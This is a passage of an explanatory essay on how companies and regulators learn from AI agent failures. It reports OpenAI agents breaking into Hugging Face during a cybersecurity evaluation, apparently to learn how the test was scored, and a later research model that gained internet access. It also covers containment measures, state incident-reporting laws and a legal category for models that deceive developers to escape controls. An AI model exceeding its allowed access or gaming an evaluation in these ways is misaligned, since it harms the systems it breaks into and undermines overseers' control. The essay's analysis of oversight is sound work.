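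Other companies can read about these failures, but nobody has shown that they changed their rules as a result. *Governing AI Agents*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, uses the March outages as a case study for managers. But other companies know about the Kiro outage mainly because employees spoke to a journalist two months later.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in

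In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", so the company accepted from the start that the failure revealed a wider danger.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The break-in was only part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so it is impossible to say whether the break-in alone would have led to a pause.

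About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During that second pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make its safety cases as rigorous as theirs.

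By 18 November, when it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had made further changes:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

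The last of these resembles what the Phoenix project lacked, a documented decision at each stage. These measures also address the decision to run a system, as well as the fault that let the agents out. OpenAI therefore does well on the first test of learning but less well on the second, because it wrote the rules itself and could relax them under pressure, as Queensland did with its conditions for leaving acceptance testing.

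The September incident is a bad sign on the fourth test because it was another containment failure so soon after the first. But it was apparently much smaller, and OpenAI responded by stopping work on its most capable models. Better monitoring can also make failures look more frequent, as it may have among the companies in Sinch's survey. A few months is too short a time to tell whether failures are becoming more frequent or are just being detected more often.

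METR published a brief outside investigation in August, within weeks of the break-in and far sooner than Queensland's inquiry. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Removing internet access limits what agents with such a motive can do but doesn't remove the motive. OpenAI's August plan did include more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more research on alignment, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intend.

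On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. A lawsuit could make other laboratories more careful or less open. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI's new rules should not count heavily against it. Records of earlier, smaller incidents have less protection, and a plaintiff can use them to argue that a company should have foreseen the danger, which discourages companies from keeping such records.

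### What the new reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the nearest equivalent to aviation's accident-reporting rules. It requires companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above US$500 million and allows fines of up to US$1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes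 it as the first state law to require such audits. They could help uncover incidents that a developer missed or did not report.

None of the three laws requires an ordinary company to report its agents' mistakes. The online shop rents its model, so it isn't a frontier developer. CIO Dive describes California's act as imposing a duty on companies that build models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the act mainly to models OpenAI has released, and in some cases to models used internally that might evade oversight.

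California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A further category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in, which apparently injured nobody, might count only under that last category.

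Under these standards, errors as large as Phoenix's would not have to be reported if an agent caused them. The roughly C$520 million in outstanding pay was well under US$1 billion, and the Canadian government had not built the software. Amazon might qualify as a developer, but an interruption to a cost-tracking service would be far too small to require a report.

Other laws cover some agent failures. If an agent leaks customers' personal data, the shop may have to tell the customers and a regulator. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. These laws could require companies to disclose some of the leaks they described to Sinch, but would not require them to report that an agent had refused thousands of valid refunds.

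Limiting the laws to large developers has advantages. There are few such developers, a failure in one of their models can affect many companies, and a state office could not usefully read a report about every mistaken refund. But lessons about launching too early usually come from the companies that launched the agents. A reporting threshold based on harm, like the one suggested for payroll errors, could cover those companies too.

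Other companies can learn from incident reports only if someone publishes their contents. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents, anonymised and combined. This protects companies that report honestly, but the summary may leave out details that other developers need, such as which check failed and who had the power to stop the run.

### WhatsApp's engineers and the opposite danger

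Companies could also draw too broad a lesson from an agent's failure. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of using AI to change the code of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The system grew from a tool for privacy checks into one with agents that could carry out multi-step tasks, and engineers accepted more than 3,000 of its changes.

The researchers observed similar rates of bugs in AI-generated and human-written code. Yet colleagues usually attributed a person's error to that person's circumstances, while they treated an AI error as a failure of the whole approach. Mao and colleagues say this created pressure for stricter checks on AI-generated code and could prevent useful work. If the shop withdrew an agent that got 2 per cent of refunds wrong and went back to clerks who got 3 per cent wrong, its customers would be worse off.

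This counter-evidence is useful but limited. Mao and colleagues work for Meta and built the system, and they don't report bug rates or how often coworkers blamed the AI. Even if the bug rates were equal, the bugs might not be equally serious, and reviewers might not have checked both kinds of code equally hard.

The unequal blame is partly reasonable, too. If an agent misreads the returns policy, every copy of it may do the same, so its error is better evidence of a general fault than one clerk's error would be. The engineers would be overreacting if they applied this reasoning to other models and tasks, or kept believing the fault was general after tests had shown it was rare.

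By contrast, Amazon has blamed a person for a failure that involved AI. The two cases would both make sense if people tend to blame whatever they have less stake in. A company that sells a coding agent would rather blame the user, while an engineer whose work is being compared with an agent's would rather blame the agent. This is an inference from two companies, and nobody seems to have tested it.

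Confusion about blame also affected how carefully people at WhatsApp reviewed AI's work. Some reviewers accepted its changes as harmless and took no responsibility for them, even when the description contradicted this. Others thought they would be liable for anything that later went wrong, which discouraged them from taking on complicated changes. Either habit would weaken a second review like the one Amazon introduced.

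Mao and colleagues recommend stating clearly that reviewers own the changes they approve. They point to one type of repair with a dedicated review team, where engineers accepted 83 per cent of the unedited AI changes. For another type, which the system sent to engineers across the organisation, they accepted 31 per cent, largely because people ignored the requests. The repairs also differed in other ways, so the dedicated team may not account for the whole gap, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the reviews were careful.

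### What small failures can teach

Most agent failures are probably small and quickly reversed, so a company can easily learn nothing from them. Suppose a shop investigates only incidents that cost more than £5,000. An agent that wrongly refunds £60 each to 20 customers a week would cost the shop £62,400 a year without triggering an investigation.

A near miss can even make people bolder. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people who knew of a near miss tended to choose a riskier option than people who didn't. They seemed to treat the lucky outcome as evidence that the danger was lower. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals after several flights, but gradually came to accept it as normal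 because the shuttles had returned safely. In January 1986 a seal failed, and seven astronauts were killed.

An agent that a company can switch off in minutes may encourage the same habit. Each quick recovery shows that the off switch works, but managers may take it as evidence that the agent is safe. A large failure is harder to ignore and may bring in an outside investigator. But it can also start a search for someone to blame, and large failures happen too rarely for anyone to measure whether the remedy worked.

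Small failures make it much easier to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose that each month the shop's agent pays about 40 customers twice, and that after a repair the number falls to 20. If the repair had done nothing and the errors were independent, the count would be 20 or lower in fewer than one month in 1,000. The shop would therefore know within weeks that the repair had probably worked.

To benefit, the shop has to count its small failures, and it can't assume that they have the same causes as the large ones. An agent could process 10,000 refunds almost perfectly, and the shop still wouldn't know what it would do with permission to delete the order database. The shop should therefore also investigate any agent incident that could have been far worse, even if it did little harm. Amazon says that it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers. The Kiro outage is a good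 reason to do so. It interrupted only a minor service, but an agent with equally broad permissions elsewhere might have deleted something essential to customers.
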